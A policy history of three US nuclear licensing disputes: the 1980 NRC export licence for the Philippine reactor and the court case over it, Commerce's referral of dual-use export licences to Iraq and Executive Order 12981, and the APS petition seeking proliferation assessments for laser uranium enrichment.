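Section 103(d) of the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to issue a licence that, in its opinion, would harm either "the common defense and security" or "the health and safety of the public". The NRC must apply this test as well as the non-proliferation criteria it applied to Tarapur. The section does not specify whether "the public" includes people in the buyer's country, or Americans who live there.

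The commission divided the reactor's possible effects by where they would occur.

| Where the effects would occur | Did the NRC think it could consider them? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| US territory, including trust territories and possessions | Yes, and it had to | Found the effects insignificant, even if the core melted |
| The global commons, such as the high seas and Antarctica | Yes, if it chose to | Reviewed them from general studies and found them insignificant |
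| American bases and citizens in the Philippines | Yes, if it chose to | Declined, and left them to the executive branch |
| The Philippines and its people | No | Did not review them |

Commissioners Kennedy and Hendrie wrote the main opinion, and Gilinsky agreed with the result. Ahearne, by then the chairman, agreed that the NRC had no power to consider effects on Filipinos. But he thought it should make a limited review of the available information on American interests there, and he abstained on the licence. Only Bradford voted against the export. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) on the scope of review records a formal vote of 2–1, because Kennedy was absent and Bradford stood aside so that his colleagues could act without delay.

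Kennedy and Hendrie relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality, a rule courts use to interpret federal statutes. Under this rule, a statute covers only conduct in the United States, or conduct with effects there, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. They found no clear instruction from Congress to protect people in the buyer's country. They also thought a wider review could intrude on Philippine sovereignty, and the Philippine government agreed. It told the court that the United States should not use concern for Americans abroad as a "disguised way" of replacing Philippine safety standards with its own.

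Other governments had raised similar objections. According to General Electric's *Comments Responding to NRC Notice Regarding Export Licensing Consideration of Extraterritorial Impacts* (1979), West Germany had opposed any American environmental review on top of its own reactor licensing in an earlier case. The State Department had warned in the same case of "major, adverse political consequences". General Electric, which also exported reactors, argued that a review based on the presence of American troops might force a country to choose between an American reactor and an American base.

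Ahearne (1980) explained the practical difficulties to a House subcommittee the day after the decision, in *Statement of John F. Ahearne*. The NRC's experts visit domestic sites to check the data about them, but they would need the host government's consent to do this abroad. Buyers often combine American equipment with parts from elsewhere, so the NRC would have to work out how an unfamiliar combination behaved. Once the reactor had shipped, the NRC could not inspect the construction or control who ran the plant. A partial review might also give the impression that the NRC was guaranteeing the plant's safety, and the buyer's government might then put less effort into its own regulation. Ahearne also said a full review would not fit within the time limits Congress had set in 1978.

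The commission expected the executive branch to consider the effects inside the Philippines. President Carter's January 1979 order required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major actions abroad, and State had prepared a "concise environmental review" of the plant. Bradford called the review "little more than a description of the reactor". On severe accidents, it said only that the consequences would resemble those in the United States, and the Energy Department had criticised it strongly. According to Bradford, State itself had suggested that the NRC review the volcanic and earthquake risks to the bases. As a result, neither State nor the NRC did the kind of technical safety review that the NRC would require for a reactor at home.

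### Two judges, two explanations

The court ruled on March 30, 1981. A third judge, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, took no part, so Wilkey and Spottswood Robinson decided the case.

Wilkey interpreted the statute himself and concluded that Congress had not required the NRC to study health and safety in the buyer's country. The 1978 Act was meant to make the United States a predictable supplier, so that other countries would accept its conditions on weapons and not turn to less careful sellers. A long safety inquiry would work against that aim. He also thought that making a licence depend on American safety standards would direct the buyer's choices almost as effectively as a law that applied in the buyer's country, even though the NRC's review would take place in Washington.

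He also relied on a House committee's statement that an export meeting the non-proliferation criteria would normally satisfy the common defence test too, "in the absence of unusual circumstances". In his view, neither the American bases nor earthquakes were unusual, since the United States also had troops near reactors in countries such as Spain and Germany, and earthquakes occur all over the world. He thought the President and the Defense Department were better placed than the NRC to judge any danger to the bases. He read "the health and safety of the public" as covering only the public inside the United States.

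Robinson upheld the licence because he thought judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own statute unless they had compelling reasons to think it wrong. But he rejected much of the NRC's reasoning. He argued that the presumption against extraterritoriality did not apply because the licensing took place entirely in the United States. He could not understand how the NRC could leave American bases out of the common defence, or how a reactor near four volcanoes and two of those bases could be an ordinary case. The NRC's own staff had said that, to their knowledge, no reactor export had been proposed so close to an American base before, which is a good answer to Wilkey's comparison with Spain and Germany.

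Robinson was also troubled that the State Department, rather than the NRC, had done the only extensive technical evaluation. Congress had given the commission a role in export licensing to use its scientific expertise, and he thought it should defer to the executive branch on foreign relations but not on engineering. Wilkey had assumed that exported reactors would meet American safety standards. Robinson cited a 1972 memorandum in which a regulatory staff member said that American manufacturers sometimes left out features required at home and sometimes tried new designs overseas first.

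The judges also disagreed about the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental impact statement before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Wilkey held that the requirement did not cover a nuclear export's effects inside another country, though he left open whether it might cover other federal actions abroad. Robinson avoided the question. He thought the NRC might not have time to write a full statement within the limits set by the 1978 Act. The staff had estimated it would take two years.

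Because no opinion had a majority, the court did not settle whether the NRC should consider dangers to Americans abroad, or how far the environmental law reached. The challengers' lawyer predicted in his comment that the next court to consider the environmental question would probably start "from square one". But the two judges agreed that the commission could not dismiss every claim of unusual circumstances, and Robinson wrote that this case came "very close to that line". Both also thought that the NRC could examine effects on the buyer's country in some cases, although Kennedy and Hendrie had said it had no jurisdiction. *Nuclear power plant licensing*, a law-journal article on the case, likewise concluded that the decision did not endanger future safety reviews of exports.

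### How good was the challengers' case?

The challengers had a better case about the bases than about the Filipino public. Even if "the public" meant only people in the United States, a serious accident near Subic Bay could have harmed American forces and left the base unusable, which seems clearly relevant to "the common defense and security". Jacob Scherr, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued more broadly in the Multinational Monitor (1981) that an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would "practically bankrupt the Philippines" and, because the United States had promoted the sale, damage American foreign policy.

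The sovereignty objection was weaker against a limited review than against the NRC's full domestic review. Bradford wanted the commission to do what it reasonably could to advise on the site, the design and the Philippine regulatory programme. He pointed out that the NRC already asked foreign governments about their nuclear activities to prevent their use for weapons, and that a safety review need not be more intrusive. Ahearne acknowledged in his testimony that the NRC could probably review a design on paper without much intrusion.

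Time was not a great obstacle either. The Philippine application had been pending for 42 months, mostly because State had asked for a delay, and the NRC had ways to extend its deadlines under the 1978 Act. Ahearne's worry about false assurance was more serious. The NRC could have stated the limits of its review, but a government that wanted the plant might still have quoted only the favourable parts. But a buyer could also take an export licence from a safety regulator as assurance that the plant was safe, even if the regulator had not reviewed safety at all.

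The challengers' main difficulty was the history of the law. The NRC had ruled in several cases in 1976 and 1977 that effects in foreign countries lay outside its export review. Congress knew of those rulings when it rewrote the export rules in 1978 and did not overturn them. Members of both chambers had worried about delay and offending buyers. Section 103(d) also refers to "the opinion of the Commission", which makes it hard for a court to require a particular kind of review. Robinson probably had the better view. The commission should have looked at the danger to the bases, but the statute was not clear enough for a court to order it to.

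A review might not have stopped the export. Bradford thought it could justify refusing a licence only in "the most extraordinary case", and the President could have overruled a refusal, as he did over Tarapur. The main use of a review would have been to give the Philippines independent advice. The Puno Commission had already found faults in the design, so the NRC could probably have added most on the volcano and earthquake risks.

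### After the decision

The NRC applied the same rule to South Korea before the court's decision. In September 1980 it approved the export of two Westinghouse reactors and refused a hearing to two groups that had raised the dangers to Korean citizens and to American bases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) gave several reasons for refusing the hearing, including that the request was more than a year late. But it also listed both dangers among the matters the commission would not consider in export licensing. Ahearne signed the main opinion with Hendrie, although Ahearne had dissented on the question of the bases in May. Bradford dissented again. The commission did examine South Korea's arrangements for guarding its nuclear plants, as the export criteria require.

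Westinghouse went on to build the Philippine plant, but it has never generated electricity. Corazon Aquino's government shelved it in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. Under Part 110, the NRC's health and safety test for exports still covers only risks to the American public.

The NRC controlled the export licence and had the engineers to review the reactor, but it left safety abroad to the buyer's government. (Three decades later it declined to assess proliferation when licensing a plant in the United States.) It offered foreign regulators information, training and advice instead. In 1980 it had cooperation agreements with eighteen countries, including the Philippines, and spent about ten staff-years annually on this help. Ahearne told Congress that he did not expect much increase, because the budget was tight and the commission needed its staff for reactors in the United States.

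## Dual-use exports and Iraq: how Commerce refers licences to other agencies

The NRC controlled the export licence in the Indian and Philippine cases, but it had no such power over the computers, machine tools and lasers that American companies sold to Iraq in the 1980s. The Commerce Department licensed these because they were dual-use items, and its rules required it to refer some applications to agencies that knew more about weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Congress wanted to know whether Commerce had made those referrals.

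### The Nuclear Referral List

Section 309(c) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the President to publish procedures for controlling dual-use items that could help someone make nuclear explosives. An executive order reproduced by govinfo delegated this task to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Department of Commerce, these items make up the Nuclear Referral List, which Commerce and Energy revise in consultation with State, Defense and the NRC. The list is still in use, and the current rule, BIS's *Nuclear nonproliferation*, marks its items with the codes "NP 1" and "NP 2".

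GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), an audit requested by Senator Glenn, describes the review process at the time. Exporters needed an individual licence for anything on the list. They also needed one for any other item if they knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it in weapons work or in sensitive plants such as those that reprocess fuel. Commerce had to refer these applications to Energy, which had the expertise in nuclear weapons.

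If either department thought other agencies should see an application, or that Commerce should deny it, the application went to the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination. Commerce, Energy, Defense, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) each had a vote there. The NRC was a member by statute but did not vote on dual-use licences. If the Subgroup could not agree, the application went to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of department heads and finally to the President.

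In practice, Commerce decided many applications alone, because from 1985 Energy delegated some of its reviews to Commerce. For more than half of the items on the list, Commerce had to consult Energy only if the buyer or intended use was nuclear, or if Energy had singled out the country as a serious concern. Energy wanted to spend less time on harmless applications so that exporters could get licences sooner.

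### What Commerce approved for Iraq

According to GAO's *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994), Commerce approved 771 licences for Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth $1.5 billion. It rejected 39 applications and returned another 323, mostly because they were incomplete. The report also explains that more than $1 billion of the approved total came from three licences for heavy trucks, which the exporters never shipped because the buyers withdrew. Aircraft, helicopters and their parts made up another $308 million. Everything else, including the computers and machine tools that later worried Congress, came to roughly $200 million at most.

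GAO counted 410 nuclear-related licence applications for exports to Iraq between October 1987 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Commerce approved 253 of them, or 62 percent, and denied 20. The approval rate was 93 percent for Brazil and 90 percent for Israel. Commerce approved 31 of 89 applications for Iraqi buyers with suspected links to weapons work.

In fiscal years 1988 and 1989, the government approved 23 licences to export computer equipment to organisations that the United Nations later linked to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Three covered personal computers for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, and six covered computers for state companies involved in enriching uranium. GAO had no evidence that these exports had contributed to a weapon, but it cited a US government assessment that Iraq may have used such computers to design weapons and to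 run the machine tools that made parts for them.

### Which applications other agencies saw

Commerce sent 63 of the Iraqi applications to the State Department for a foreign-policy review. State recommended approving 58 and rejecting five, and Commerce followed its advice each time.

Much of the detail about Energy and Defense comes from the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study completed in June 1991. The Wisconsin Project campaigned for tighter controls, and the study urged Congress to take dual-use licensing away from Commerce. The study used a list of licences that Commerce had released that March, but the list was not entirely reliable. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Commerce's inspector general had found alterations to 68 of the 771 entries. In one case, according to the Wisconsin Project, Commerce had deleted a note that the buyer, a radar factory, was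 "involved in military matters".

Defense saw an Iraqi application only if the goods might be diverted to the Soviet bloc or if the application reached the Subgroup, where Defense had a vote. When the concern was diversion, Defense could advise on that risk but not on what Iraq itself might do with the goods. The Subgroup saw only 24 of the 771 approved cases, about 3 percent. That share overstates the problem, because a nuclear committee had little reason to look at trucks and helicopters. Still, the choice of cases was odd. The Subgroup considered a $24,390 computer for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission but not a $2.8 million one for the same buyer.

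The study also listed twenty computer licences, worth about $5.6 million in total, that Commerce had approved without consulting Energy. A single sale to Iraq's postal and telephone organisation accounted for $3.6 million. The study considered all twenty to be violations of section 309(c), but whether they were depends on whether Energy's delegations covered them. GAO's audit does not settle this because it counted missed referrals only from October 1987, and these applications were probably older. Their case numbers are all lower than that of a licence approved in January 1987.

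Commerce approved $87,000 worth of precision electronic and photographic equipment for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission without any outside review, which is hard to excuse because the rules required Energy to review exports to nuclear users. It also approved $200,000 worth of computers for Al-Qaqaa, where Iraq designed nuclear weapons, without consulting Energy. But GAO found that, at the time, the government had identified only the Atomic Energy Commission as a sensitive Iraqi buyer.

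Consulting another agency did not always help. In early 1988 Commerce and Energy approved the export of $1.4 million worth of machine tools and lasers to an Iraqi buyer whose stated purposes included work on rocket casings. State and Defense did not see the applications. The obvious danger was missiles, but Energy's expertise was in nuclear weapons.

### Missed referrals and the policy of trade with Iraq

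The House Government Operations Committee blamed Commerce for questionable sales to Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws in U.S. Export Policy Helped Iraq, Report Says* (1991), the committee found that poor coordination and an "institutional bias to promote exports" had probably combined to let the sales through. In one case it cited, Commerce had not told Defense before approving the sale of furnaces that could cast uranium for bomb cores. A presidential order stopped that sale at the last minute. The committee wanted an independent agency to license sensitive technology.

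But the government also wanted to trade with Iraq. In 1982, State took Iraq off its list of countries that supported terrorism, and within two months the government had approved the sale of six aircraft. GAO described the policy as support for "benign trade", meant to improve relations and help rebuild Iraq's economy after its war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that when Commerce released its list of licences, a Bush administration official called the sales legal and "a reflection of this nation's foreign policy". A speech printed in the Texas Observer (1992) cited a directive from President George H. W. Bush ordering better relations with Iraq, but Bush took office in 1989, so his directive cannot explain the earlier approvals.

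Commerce officials argued that they had little legal power to refuse licences. National security controls covered exports to a list of mainly Communist countries, and Iraq was not on it. Controls on missile technology and on chemical and biological weapons began only in the late 1980s. This defence is reasonable for many ordinary items, but not for those on the Nuclear Referral List, because their licensing criteria included the buyer country's non-proliferation record. Commerce did deny some nuclear-related applications for Iraq.

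Commerce also seems to have known enough about Iraq's missile work. In November 1986 Defense warned it in writing that a large Iraqi site called Sa'ad 16 was developing missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project. Commerce later approved seven computer licences for the organisation that ran the site. In January 1987 it also approved $850,000 worth of measuring and testing equipment for the site's "Research and Development Center". Defense staff apparently objected to the equipment, but nobody escalated the objection. Licensing officials knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme. A State official told GAO that they had worried about it but had not known that Iraq was enriching uranium.

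None of this is evidence of a policy of arming Iraq. The government refused Iraq most kinds of military equipment throughout the decade, and it was stricter with nuclear-related applications for Iraq than with those for most other countries of concern. Trade policy probably explains more of the approvals than the missed referrals do. State favoured the sale in 58 of the 63 cases it reviewed, so sending it more applications would have stopped few exports, although Defense might have stopped more.

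### The 1994 audit

For its 1994 audit, GAO used computer records of all dual-use applications from fiscal years 1985 to 1992 for 36 countries on Commerce's list of proliferation concerns. It identified about 55,000 approved nuclear-related licences, worth $29 billion, and 86 percent of these were for computers. It then examined decisions from 1988 to 1992 for eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

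For those eight countries, Commerce approved 24,048 of 27,567 applications and denied 289. GAO thought most of the decisions were sensible, since about 90 percent of the approvals went to buyers such as hospitals, banks and factories that were not on Energy's watch list. But 1,508 approvals went to organisations involved in, or suspected of, making nuclear weapons or the material for them. The counts are approximate because some commodity codes also covered items with no nuclear controls, and some applications that Commerce should have referred to other agencies but did not were missing.

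Few applications got far. Of 34,281 applications for the 36 countries between 1988 and 1992, Commerce decided about half without consulting Energy. Energy then made its recommendation on about 93 percent of the rest without involving any other agency. GAO recorded how the applications ended at each level:

| Highest level of review | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned, pending or other |
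|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy | 15,828 | 14,205 | 101 | 1,515 |
| Subgroup | 1,140 | 695 | 112 | 333 |
| Committee of assistant secretaries | 104 | 30 | 6 | 68 |
| Board of department heads | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| President | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Energy generally had to send applications it wanted denied to the Subgroup, so its low number of denials does not show that it was lenient. But many sensitive cases never reached other agencies. Energy passed on only 26 percent of the applications it received for the most sensitive buyers on its own watch list, because it thought the rest involved items of little technical importance.

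GAO found that from October 1987 to May 1992, Commerce approved about 130 licences for items on the Nuclear Referral List that it should have sent to Energy. Officials blamed many of these on one inexperienced licensing officer, and in October 1991 Commerce began requiring a second officer to check each decision. GAO thought Energy would have approved many of the licences anyway. It estimated that seven of the computer licences might have reached the Subgroup, which might have denied two.

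Commerce also approved nearly 1,500 licences for items that were not on the Nuclear Referral List but were going to buyers on Energy's watch list. About 500 were for the most sensitive buyers. Energy had originally wanted to see all such applications, but over the years it had repeatedly told Commerce not to send certain ones. Commerce's officers came to treat the watch list as a rough guide. Officials in both departments agreed that some of these applications should have gone to Energy, but the departments had no shared rule for deciding which.

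Defense and ACDA complained instead that only Commerce and Energy saw every nuclear-related application, so the other agencies could not ask for a case they did not know about. This mattered because the agencies tended to vote differently. Of the applications that went from the Subgroup to the committee of assistant secretaries between March 1991 and July 1992, Defense had voted to deny 63 percent, ACDA 50 percent, Energy 47 percent, Commerce 13 percent and State 8 percent. Defense officials thought Energy paid too much attention to how advanced an item was and too little to politics in the buyer's country.

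ACDA proposed that every application sent to Energy should go to the other agencies at the same time. Commerce objected that this would be slow and expensive, and that the other agencies had no information that Commerce and Energy lacked. The cost was a fair concern, but the voting figures suggest that the agencies judged the risks of the same applications differently.

Wider review did not guarantee caution either. In 1989 the government approved the export of two grinding machines to a Pakistani military buyer on Energy's watch list. The machines cost $1.5 million and could make critical parts for nuclear weapons. The government had first denied the licence, but the Subgroup changed its mind after the exporter argued that diversion was unlikely. The Subgroup had earlier recommended against selling the same buyer less than $2,000 worth of Kevlar fabric. The licence required the exporter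 to report regularly on the machines, but according to Commerce officials it never did.

GAO recommended that Commerce and Energy agree on which watch-list applications Commerce should refer. It also wanted the two departments to report regularly to the Subgroup on licences they had approved without it, so that all five voting agencies could agree on which cases to review together. Commerce and Energy officials disagreed that referrals to the Subgroup needed to change.

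### Executive Order 12981

President Bill Clinton changed the process on December 5, 1995, with Executive Order 12981 (Federal Register, *Administration of Export Controls*, 1995). The Export Administration Act, the law behind Commerce's controls, had expired in August 1994 (Clinton's message to Congress, House of Representatives, *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations*, 1995), so he relied mainly on emergency powers.

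The order gave State, Defense, Energy and ACDA authority to review any licence application submitted to Commerce. Commerce could also choose to consult other agencies, such as the NRC. An agency could tell Commerce that it did not want to see certain types of application.

Commerce has nine days after registering an application to check it and refer it. Each reviewing agency then has ten days to ask for missing information and thirty days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If an agency does not reply in time, the order treats it as having no objection, so an overworked agency can consent by default to an export it has not examined.

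When the agencies disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the agencies' recommendations and decides without a vote. An agency that disagrees can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority. The next appeal is to the Export Administration Review Board, where the heads of the agencies also decide by majority, and the last is to the President.

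A Senate-confirmed official must sign an agency's first appeal, and the head of the agency must sign any later ones. This discourages minor disputes, but it also means a specialist who sees a danger must persuade a busy political appointee to appeal within five days.

### A disputed X-ray machine

A dispute from fiscal year 1990 shows what the order changed. Commerce approved the export of a flash X-ray system, which can be used in testing nuclear weapons, to a buyer suspected of prohibited nuclear work. Most of the other Subgroup agencies had voted to deny the licence. Some of them wanted to take the case to a committee of the National Security Council, but Commerce did not recognise that committee's authority and thought they should have appealed to the committee of assistant secretaries. The regulations contained no procedure for such an appeal, and the government published one only in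 February 1991.

Suppose instead that Commerce had registered the same application on March 1, 1996, after the order took effect. If everyone used all the time allowed, the dispute would have run as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce refers the application | 9 days | March 10 |
| Defense and ACDA recommend denial, with reasons | 30 days | April 9 |
| The Operating Committee's chair approves the export | 14 days | April 23 |
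| Defense appeals to the assistant secretaries | 5 days | April 28 |
| The assistant secretaries vote | 11 days | May 9 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the Board | 5 days | May 14 |
| The Board votes | 11 days | May 25 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the President | 5 days | May 30 |

The steps add up to ninety days, the order's limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. The order sets no deadline for the President's decision. Applications can also take longer than ninety days, because the limit excludes time officials spend investigating the buyer, seeking assurances from its government or waiting for information from the exporter.

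Defense and ACDA would have needed one more of the five assistant secretaries' votes to block the export. Judging by the voting record from 1991 and 1992, it would most likely have come from Energy. Commerce could have kept appealing, but it could no longer have approved the export over a majority that had appealed against it. State absorbed ACDA in 1999, leaving four departments, and the 1995 text has no rule for breaking a tie.

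The order would have helped with some of the Iraqi cases too. Defense could have asked to see every application for Sa'ad 16 and would have had a clear way to appeal when its staff objected. But it might still have lost, because State wanted the trade, Commerce usually favoured exports, and the final appeal was to a President whose administration supported both.

For some exports, the agencies decide by majority vote from the start, rather than the chair of the Operating Committee deciding first. Clinton amended the order to require this when he later moved certain communications satellites and jet-engine technology from State's control to Commerce's, according to the American Presidency Project. He presumably wanted to reassure the agencies that Commerce would not approve sensitive exports over their objections.

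Congress replaced the expired export law in 2018. The new law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Administration of export controls*, includes a statement that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order. The order applies to all licence applications under the Export Administration Regulations, including those for AI chips.

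## Laser enrichment, 2010–2013: a domestic licence and the risk of proliferation

India, the Philippines and Iraq were all buying from American suppliers, but the uranium enrichment plant that the NRC licensed in North Carolina in September 2012 would keep its technology in the United States. Some physicists still feared that it would help other countries make weapons. Nearly two years earlier, the American Physical Society (APS), a membership body for physicists, had asked the NRC to make companies assess this risk when applying to build such plants. The NRC issued the licence while it was still considering the request, and turned the request down eight months later.

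### Why lasers worried physicists

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Most power reactors need a few percent, and weapons about 90 percent. Commercial plants enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors separate the isotopes by their slight difference in mass. Laser enrichment uses light of a precise wavelength to add energy only to atoms or molecules containing one isotope (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). This changes their properties, so the plant can separate them from the rest. The North Carolina plant would have used SILEX, a process developed by the Australian company Silex Systems.

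Francis Slakey of the APS told a congressional briefing that SILEX was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges at separating uranium isotopes, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). A country might therefore be able to enrich uranium in a smaller, more easily hidden building. Inspectors already struggled to find secret centrifuge plants, and Iran had recently concealed the early construction of one at Qom.

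James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought laser plants might also use less electricity and produce fewer emissions. Many details of SILEX were secret, and outsiders did not know how well it could make weapons-grade uranium. Acton said he would worry less if it turned out to be bad at making it.

An enrichment plant for weapons can be far smaller than one for reactor fuel. Acton gave the example of A.Q. Khan, who copied centrifuge technology from the Netherlands for Pakistan's weapons programme. Khan's plant had 3,000 centrifuges and was less than a hundredth the size of today's commercial plants.

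A rough calculation gives a similar result. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units if the leftover uranium still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The NRC has since licensed a laser plant in Kentucky to perform up to 6 million units a year, about 1,250 times as much. The comparison assumes that lasers would work well on a small scale and at high enrichment, which outsiders could not check.

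The North Carolina plant could help another country if someone stole the design, as Khan had stolen centrifuge plans, or if the plant's success persuaded other governments to develop their own versions of laser enrichment. More than a dozen countries had studied the technique for decades without mastering it on an industrial scale, according to a Global Security Newswire article that the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011), an anti-nuclear-weapons group, enclosed with its letters to the State Department. Acton expected other countries to want the technology if the American plant succeeded, and thought the United States would then find it harder to criticise them. Guards and security clearances can help prevent theft, but they do little to stop other governments from developing the technology themselves.

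### The petition and the licence

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), majority-owned by GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy, applied to build the plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. In September 2009 eight scientists and policy experts asked the NRC to consider proliferation risk explicitly in its licensing decision. In July 2010 the commission's spokesman, David McIntyre, responded to such concerns by saying that the law did not require a proliferation assessment and that the normal security review was enough.

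Slakey filed the APS petition, known as PRM-70-9, on November 10, 2010. It proposed adding one requirement to Part 70, the NRC's rules for domestic licensing of special nuclear material. Anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant would have to include an assessment of the proliferation risks of building and running it. The APS left the choice of method to the NRC but suggested that NRC staff could review the assessment with other agencies.

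The APS complained that the NRC looked at issues relevant to proliferation in separate parts of an application and never brought them together. It gave three examples of questions that this approach might miss:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without being detected?
- Does the technology need unusual components that governments could track?

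The NRC received comments from 2,389 people and groups. Most sent identical emails in support, so the total is weak evidence of how many had studied the question. Of the 52 other letters, 50 supported the petition, including some from members of Congress. The nuclear industry's representative and one individual opposed it.

A licensing board authorised the Wilmington licence on September 19, 2012, and the NRC's staff issued it on September 25, according to the NRC's reply to a correspondent who had asked for a proliferation assessment before licensing. In a paper that an NRC document list dates to October 25, the staff recommended that the commissioners deny the petition. The commissioners agreed in May 2013, and the Federal Register published the denial on June 6.

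### The NRC's reasons

The NRC gave its main reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It argued that its rules already addressed proliferation at the plants it licensed. Operators had to guard nuclear material, measure it and report any loss. They could give classified information only to people who had clearance and needed it for their work. NRC staff inspected these protections every year with help from the Energy Department. The staff also checked that plants did not enrich uranium beyond their licensed limits.

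This was a good answer on theft and diversion. One of the petition's two opponents pointed out that the APS had not identified a particular security rule that was too weak.

The NRC also argued that a company was unsuited to write a proliferation assessment because it had no access to government intelligence, and that the State, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments could judge other countries' intentions and abilities much better. Slakey replied that the NRC could call on other agencies, particularly the Energy Department, to check the company's assessment. The assessment would then have been a starting point for a government review, though the proposed rule did not require one.

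Acton saw a contradiction in the NRC's position. McIntyre had said that the commission needed neither its own staff to assess proliferation nor another agency's help in preparing an assessment. Acton asked how the NRC could know that protecting secrets and material was enough to prevent proliferation if it had nobody qualified to assess it. The commission later answered that it stayed in regular contact with the agencies that had the expertise.

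The NRC said that it knew of no enrichment technology too small or efficient to detect. The Wilmington site would cover nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet. GLE's plant would be a third to a half smaller than a comparable centrifuge plant but would use a similar amount of energy, which weakens the case that laser plants would be easier to hide. But the size of the Wilmington plant did not address the concern Acton had raised in Physics Today, that another country would build a much smaller one.

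The NRC's least convincing argument was that other countries would not necessarily copy a technology just because the United States had licensed it, since they would also need money, expertise and political will. That is true, but many countries had already put money and scientists into laser enrichment, and a working plant could persuade them to put in more. The NRC added that it did not consider whether a licence might show that a technology was feasible. In its view, the President and Congress should decide whether to hold back a technology to prevent proliferation, as President Carter had done with reprocessing. Some supporters of the petition also cited Carter's decision, as evidence that the United States could give up a civilian technology when the risk was too great.

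The commissioners did not accept everything in the staff's draft. In *Staff Requirements* (2013), they told the staff to review the rules periodically so that the rules would remain adequate for enrichment and reprocessing technologies the NRC had not licensed before. They also wanted the staff to explain to the public what "proliferation" meant in the NRC's work, because the rules used the word without defining it. Chairman Allison Macfarlane called the existing system "robust and strong" in her voting comments but wanted "a more comprehensive strategy" for assessing new technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*.

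After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the petition, the American Physical Society urged companies to commission independent assessments voluntarily (*APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation*, 2013).

### Who assessed the risk?

GLE had already commissioned a review of the proliferation risk. The reviewers concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater risk than a centrifuge plant, and that countries seeking nuclear weapons lacked the technical ability to copy it. A company representative told Physics Today that GLE could not publish the review because it contained proprietary information. Acton said the review was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies. GLE did not submit it with the licence application, and the NRC did not consider it.

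The APS cited this review as evidence that an assessment need not be expensive or reveal secrets. The review also supports the NRC's view that a company's assessment might not be worth much. A rule that asked for an assessment without setting a standard for it could have produced many more reviews like this one.

The State Department assessed SILEX in 1999, when the United States and Australia made a 123 agreement to transfer the technology. The NRC took part in the assessment and later relied on it to argue that the executive branch had considered the risks before GLE applied for a licence. State refused to release the assessment or a summary. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy had heard that State found potentially serious risks if many countries adopted the technology but thought the practical danger was limited because SILEX was unlikely to succeed commercially. If this second-hand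 account is right, the assessment gave little support for licensing a commercial plant in 2012.

The Committee asked the State Department for a new assessment in 2010 and again in 2011. The department would not tell Global Security Newswire whether it planned one. The department may have made a classified assessment, but nobody outside the government knows of one that considered how the Wilmington plant might affect other countries.

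### Could an assessment have stopped the licence?

The APS's proposed rule did not require the NRC to refuse a licence if the assessment found a high risk. But the Atomic Energy Act already barred the commission from licensing a plant that would harm the common defence and security. Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC in 2010, said that evaluating a plant for proliferation risk was "certainly well within our authority as a regulator".

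The commissioners also seem to have avoided ruling out a refusal. The staff's draft said that the possibility that a licence would prove a technology viable was "not a valid regulatory basis" for denying the licence. According to the edits in *Staff Requirements*, the commissioners changed this to say it was not a "consideration" in licensing. The new wording described the NRC's practice without saying the law required it.

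A refusal would still have been unlikely. Other countries were already studying laser enrichment, so the NRC would have had to judge how much an American plant would add to the risk of proliferation. GE Hitachi's representatives and a US official also argued that a refusal would return the rights to Australia and that the United States would then lose control of the technology. The NRC said it had not considered this argument either.

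An assessment might have had more effect on export controls. Slakey said that the carbon dioxide lasers used in SILEX were easy to get, but that only about half a dozen manufacturers in the world could make its high-vacuum components. Governments could have watched sales of those components for signs of a secret plant. When the APS asked about tracking components, the NRC pointed to its existing export lists and its contacts with Commerce. It did not say whether those lists covered the parts a small laser plant would need.

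The petition also came too late to affect Wilmington unless the NRC delayed the licence, so a new rule would have mattered more for the next application. The NRC issued the licence 22 months after the APS filed, and it would have had to propose and adopt the rule within that time.

### The Paducah licence

GLE did not build the Wilmington plant. It gave up the licence in January 2021 as part of a change of ownership, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. Silex now owns 51 percent of the company, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, owns the rest. In June 2025 GLE completed a new application for a plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

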